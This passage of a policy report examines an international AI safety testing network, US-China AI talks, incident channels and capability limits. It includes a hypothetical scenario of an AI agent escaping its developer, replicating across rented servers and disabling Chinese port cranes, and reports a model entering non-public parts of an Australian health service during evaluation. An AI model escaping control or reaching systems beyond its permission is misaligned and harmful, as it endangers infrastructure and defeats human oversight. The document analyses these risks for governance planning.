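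Opening membership to all states could also change the Network's priorities. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) compares fifteen AI initiatives and finds that those that select members by shared values tend to emphasise rights and safety, while those open to everyone give more attention to sovereignty and development.

### How middle powers and the Global South see the choice

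Most countries have had little chance to choose whether to join. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and only seven countries took part in all of them.

Governments that do take part often want to build capacity more than they want test methods. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. This helps explain the appeal of WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation that offers training. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) reports that Ethiopia's government describes joining as part of its commitment to digital transformation and technology cooperation. However, participants in a discussion summarised by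 Tanner and colleagues thought WAICO was more about appearances.

Kenya chose to join the Network. Its envoy, Ambassador Thigo, said the group would share knowledge and "avoid fragmented governance that could hold back innovation", according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Kenya may also show whether the Network's methods spread. A bill proposed in 2026 would require AI providers to assess risks and a regulator to accredit AI auditors, who would need methods and could adopt the Network's.

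One member cannot represent a whole continent, though. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an African institute that would do its own testing and represent African priorities abroad. Regional bodies could also follow the EU's model and hold seats themselves. If the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations each had one, the Network would represent 98 UN members instead of 35, with only two more seats. But the EU's AI Office has staff and legal powers, and a regional seat without them would do little to improve the Network's input legitimacy in practice.

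India has kept its options open. It is not a member of the Network, but it hosted the Delhi summit, where the Network's members planned to meet, and has joined the American-led supply-chain coalition. StudyIQ's *India’s voice must resonate in global AI conversations*, a summary for exam candidates, warns that India could lose influence over AI rules by staying out. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that India, Singapore and South Korea gain influence by delaying commitments, siding with a great power only on some matters, and helping rival systems work together. On this view, membership is worthwhile as long as it does not require a country to choose a side.

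### If the Network openly served security

If the Network openly adopted a security purpose, the effect on its acceptance would depend on whose security the members meant. It would probably lose little support if the purpose were to protect people from dangerous models. Bahrain and Sierra Leone, both outside the Network, signed the Paris Declaration on the dangers of such models in November 2026.

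Defence ministries in Washington, London and Canberra might value the Network more if it declared that its purpose was to compete with China, especially if it began to produce secret findings they could use. Outsiders would get less from it, because they benefit mainly from what it publishes, and they would have more reason to doubt its guidance. Few regulators can check for themselves why the Network chose one benchmark over another, so they have to trust that the reasons were technical.

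The loss would be greatest among countries that want good relations with both powers. A Kenyan regulator could now tell auditors to use the Network's methods without offending anyone, but might hesitate if doing so looked like joining a coalition against Beijing. Singapore would find it harder to act as a go-between. China would be more likely to oppose the methods in SC 42 and could more easily find the other votes needed to block them.

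No member has left over NIST's aim of countering "authoritarian influence". Kenya and Singapore can treat that aim as one member's opinion, which they could not do if it were in a mission statement they had signed.

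## Can the Network help prevent or manage an AI catastrophe?

Regulators can take months to decide whose test methods to accept. If an AI agent damaged power grids in several countries within a day, governments would have to rely on the methods and contacts they already had. The Network could prepare some of these in advance, though its published work has so far dealt with ordinary testing. An emergency involving Chinese models, companies or computers would also require help from the Chinese government. The US government began to arrange that help in 2026, apparently without the Network.

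### What governments need from one another

| Need | Example | What the Network could supply | What needs China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared danger thresholds | A score at which a model counts as able to attack a power grid | Tests and rules for running them, but so far no failing scores | Agreement to apply the same threshold to Chinese models |
| Early warning | News that a coming model is much better at hacking | Results on any model that members can get | Results on Chinese models before their release |
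| Incident notification | A message that an agent has escaped | A definition of an incident and a standard form for reporting one | Someone in Beijing who sends and receives the messages |
| Verification of promises | Proof that a company has stopped training a model | Research on methods | Access to Chinese data centres, probably in return for access to American ones |
| Crisis communication | A call between leaders to explain that an attack was an accident | Almost nothing | A leader or commander who answers |

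The members could help most with setting the thresholds at which governments must act, because these depend on details that testers understand. In the British and American test of Kimi K3, for example, that Chinese model completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. A threshold of five successes would require governments to act on only the American models, while a threshold of one would also include Kimi K3.

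Luck also affects the result. A model that succeeds 40 per cent of the time in the long run would still succeed at least five times in about 37 per cent of ten-attempt tests. If testers made 100 attempts and set the threshold at 50 successes, the same model would reach it in only about 3 per cent of tests. Testers can tell governments how many attempts they need, but not how much hacking ability is too much. Washington and Beijing each have a reason to prefer a threshold that the other's models would reach.

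Governments would also have to decide which incidents to report. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia and the United States both belong to the Network, but it has published no procedure for reporting such a case. It is unclear whether the United States would have had to tell China if the model had entered a Chinese government system instead.

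### The talks of May and September

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Anthropic had recently given a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills, which made AI more urgent for both governments. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the China analyst Lizzi Lee writes that Chinese officials at first suspected Mythos was American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Later, she writes, they worried that American companies would build such tools and keep them from China while Chinese telephone and transport networks remained exposed. Lee thought this worry gave Beijing a real reason to support an agreement on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication.

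Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in May that the US and Chinese governments were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. He doubted that the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he said Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world". Chinese officials object to a few countries writing rules for everyone, so they are unlikely to accept that as the purpose of the talks.

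The American position was just as mixed in September. Early in the month Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. About two weeks later he announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026).

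President Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments agreed to create a regular dialogue and an incident channel. Their statements differ slightly. The American wording below is from the White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording is from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

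| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

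The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept the old name. The difference matters because neither text defines an incident. A Chinese official could reasonably read "AI incident" to include a failed self-driving taxi, while an American official might report only a model that threatened national security.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, added that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. So the two governments had agreed to talk and to warn each other, but had not agreed to any limits.

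The Chinese text also promises a memorandum between the two armed forces on preventing crises and communicating during them. This may matter as much as the AI channel, since an AI-driven attack on a port could look like the start of a war. But a crisis line is useful only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency.

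### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was offering to discuss the Network's own subject with China, which is not a member.

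Several moves in the other direction followed the next week. On 15 November the United States and its partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November.

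Accounts of the meeting differ on how much they agreed about AI:

- BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, without listing any.
- Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), a Reuters report.
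- The Chinese account, which Xiong (2026) edited as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. In it, Xi calls for closer communication on AI's security risks and for keeping AI "under human control", and Trump calls for more cooperation on "super intelligence".
- Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) emphasises the disagreement, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

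Both leaders probably endorsed human control in general terms. The military promise is plausible, because Xi and President Biden already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But so far the only evidence for it is Bessent's loose description. He spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions", then of "major military actions". Under the narrower version, a general could approve an operation and let a machine choose every target. The report of "minimum guardrails" has the weakest support, since neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account contains the phrase.

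No joint text from Shenzhen has become public. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, and the leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A week before the summit, there was no public sign that the incident channel had opened, and neither government had explained who would staff it or what the receiving side should do after a warning.

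Bessent saw no conflict between the military promise and competition. In the same interview, he defended the chip limits and argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. Rivals can cooperate and compete at the same time, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up a hotline while building more missiles. But this combination makes the dialogue fragile. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip limits among the things analysts expect to test the détente. Beijing could suspend the dialogue in protest, as it has done with military talks before.

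### Did any testing institute take part?

Neither government is publicly known to have sent anyone from a testing institute. Bessent led the American side in the talks that produced the channel, alongside negotiations on tariffs and farm exports. The American institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which was writing the chip rules. CnAISDA, the association that represents Chinese AI safety bodies abroad, has no publicly known role.

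Institute staff may still have helped behind the scenes, since some senior American staff were reportedly moving to the White House that autumn. The Treasury also has few people who could prepare an exchange on testing methods.

The talks therefore give little support to neofunctionalism. The channel is a security arrangement about AI, but it connects two countries that have never run a published joint test, and finance officials and national leaders pushed for it. The Network's members had not found that they needed a channel to Beijing to continue testing. Alarm over one company's model seems to have done more to bring about the talks than all the joint tests did.

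Politics may now be influencing testing. If the dialogue does exchange testing methods, leaders rather than testers will have created a demand for technical work. Similarly, the designs of the seismologists who monitored nuclear tests became useful once governments wanted a treaty. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Officials who meet regularly might find new tasks to share, as Lindberg expected of civil servants in Brussels, but these officials have barely begun meeting, so it is too early to look for that effect.

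Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. The Network's guidance would suit these exchanges well. It is already public, so the American side could bring it to the first session without asking permission.

### An agent that crosses borders

The hardest practical question is how to warn China without giving it secrets. A hypothetical incident shows what different arrangements would do.

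At midnight, an AI agent under test at an American company copies itself to rented servers in Singapore. Each copy looks for computers with the same unpatched flaw, and the number of copies doubles every hour. The company notices at 2 a.m. and tells the American government at 3. At 9 a.m. the agent reaches the computers that direct cranes at Ningbo, a large Chinese port, and the cranes stop.

Suppose first that the Network has become a group of allies that share classified information. By 4 a.m. its members have the agent's full logs. British analysts work out how it spreads, and Singapore shuts down the first servers. Nobody tells the Chinese government, because the logs are secret and no official has authority to release part of them. Chinese investigators trace the attack to servers that an American company had rented. An American diplomat reaches the right person in Beijing at 1 p.m.,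 four hours after the cranes stopped. In that time, the number of copies in China has grown sixteenfold, and Chinese commanders have been wondering whether the attack is deliberate.

A two-level system would keep the same inner group and add a narrow channel to China. At 4 a.m. a duty officer in Washington would also send Beijing a one-page form with the time of the escape, the flaw the agent exploits, a way to recognise its traffic, a way to stop it, and a statement that nobody ordered the attack. Chinese engineers would then have five hours to protect Ningbo before the agent got there.

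| | Allied network only | Two-level system |
|---|---|---|
| Speed among allies | Fast | Equally fast, if the form does not hold up the inner group |
| Speed to China | Slow, because officials must improvise | Fast, if the duty officer already has permission to send the form |
| Trust | China learns of the agent from the damage | China gets instructions that it can test at once |
| Leakage | Little reaches China on purpose, though China can capture the agent | The form also reveals a flaw and some of what the Americans can detect |

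For the narrow channel to be fast, the governments would need to agree long before an incident on what the form contains and who may send it. If five agencies had to approve every form, the diplomat might get through first. According to EconoTimes, LaRoche made the same point about the real channel in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice or common idea of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

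Leakage is a drawback, but a limited one once the agent is running on Chinese computers. American intelligence officers might object if they had been using the same flaw to spy on China, but Chinese engineers can by then study the agent themselves, so keeping its methods secret no longer protects much. Leakage matters more if the agent has not left American servers, because a warning would reveal to Beijing that a company had built something dangerous and lost control of it, and perhaps where to look for it.

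Beijing might also doubt the message, since an attacker would say that nobody ordered the attack. Working instructions for stopping it are better evidence than the denial, because an attacker would not normally provide them.

Now suppose the agent escapes from a Chinese company and targets American hospitals. The allied network would probably learn of it from the hospitals or, with luck, from intelligence. A narrow channel would give Beijing a quick way to send a warning, but it could not make Chinese officials willing to send one. They would be more willing if they had received honest warnings before, and less willing if they expected Washington to publish the message or use it to justify new chip limits.

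The real channel connects only the United States and China, leaving out the other nine members of the Network. In the example, Singapore hosts the first servers, so Chinese engineers might need to reach Singapore as quickly as Washington. The Network could help by writing a common form for all its members and China, and by rehearsing with invented incidents, as the seismologists practised on earthquakes.

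### Would closer security ties help?

Closer security ties would help members detect danger in two ways that openly published tests cannot. With common clearances and protected computers, members could check one another's results on biological weapons, and intelligence agencies might learn of a dangerous foreign model before its release.

The cost is that China would have more reason to doubt what the members told it. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new Chinese model is dangerous, and then receives a warning about it. A neutral technical body would warn about 90 per cent of dangerous models and mistakenly about 10 per cent of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, Beijing should now put the chance of danger at

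0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69 per cent.

Now let the warning come from a security alliance with better intelligence, which catches 95 per cent of dangerous models. Beijing believes that the alliance would also condemn 60 per cent of harmless Chinese models, because it wants to reduce their sales. The same calculation gives

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 28 per cent.

The alliance is slightly better at finding danger but much worse at persuading China that the danger is real. The numbers are invented. The result depends on what China believes about the alliance's motives, so it can hold even if the alliance is honest. The Treasury secretary's remarks about winning the race would not reassure China.

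Warnings about a rival's models lose the most credibility. A government embarrasses itself when it admits that a model from its own country has escaped, so the rival has less reason to suspect a commercial motive. An incident channel could therefore survive considerable security alignment, provided each side mostly used it to report its own accidents. Security alignment would do much more damage to shared thresholds and early warnings about the other side's models.

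The Chinese reaction to Mythos fits both parts of this argument. Officials at first distrusted an American claim about an American model, which shows that even that kind of statement can look self-serving when it describes a product as powerful. They took the claim more seriously when they considered what such a model could do to their own networks. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, concluded that Washington should consider including China in arrangements for defensive use, so that China could also strengthen its critical infrastructure. Critics would answer that a tool that finds flaws in a country's own networks can also find them in another country's. Sharing the list of flaws, rather than the model, would reduce this risk.

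Evidence that a rival can check partly overcomes distrust. If a member tests an open-weight Chinese model with published questions, engineers in Beijing can repeat the test instead of trusting the result. They cannot check findings from spies or secret datasets, because sharing the proof would expose the source. Closer security alignment among members would produce more warnings based on such secret evidence, which are the hardest to pass on to a rival.

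On balance, the members would do better to keep classified sharing in separate arrangements among governments that already trust one another, as Britain and Canada have done, and leave the Network to publish methods and forms that China can use. But with a strict separation, the Network's public work might omit a dangerous model that analysts know about from secret sources, and Kenya, which has no intelligence-sharing arrangement like the Five Eyes, might learn of it last.

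### Limits on capability

The Network is unusually well placed to study a question that two AI companies recently raised. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

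OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure for such limits. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better predictions. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). For example, a model that gives every correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one half lowers the perplexity to 2.

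Perplexity is hard to compare across companies because their models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models give a sentence the same overall probability, 1 in 2²⁰. If one divides the sentence into ten pieces, its perplexity is 4. If the other divides it into twenty, its perplexity is 2, although neither has predicted the sentence better. Testers can correct for this by measuring per character. They would also have to agree on the text and keep it from developers, since a model trained on the text will predict it very well. OpenAI's published figures, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, measure how well its models predict the company's code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test because they cannot use that code.

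Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sharing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. Task-based tests would capture more of what models can do, but companies could train for the tests, and governments would argue about which tasks to include.

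The Network's members know these problems from their joint tests, and they could compare the candidate measures on open models without needing any secrets. They could not enforce a limit, because it would apply to unreleased models, which they have no right to inspect. China would also have to accept the limit before long. In its 2026 evaluations, CAISI estimated that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind the American frontier. If a limit held American companies at that frontier and Chinese developers kept up their pace, Chinese models would pass it in less than a year.
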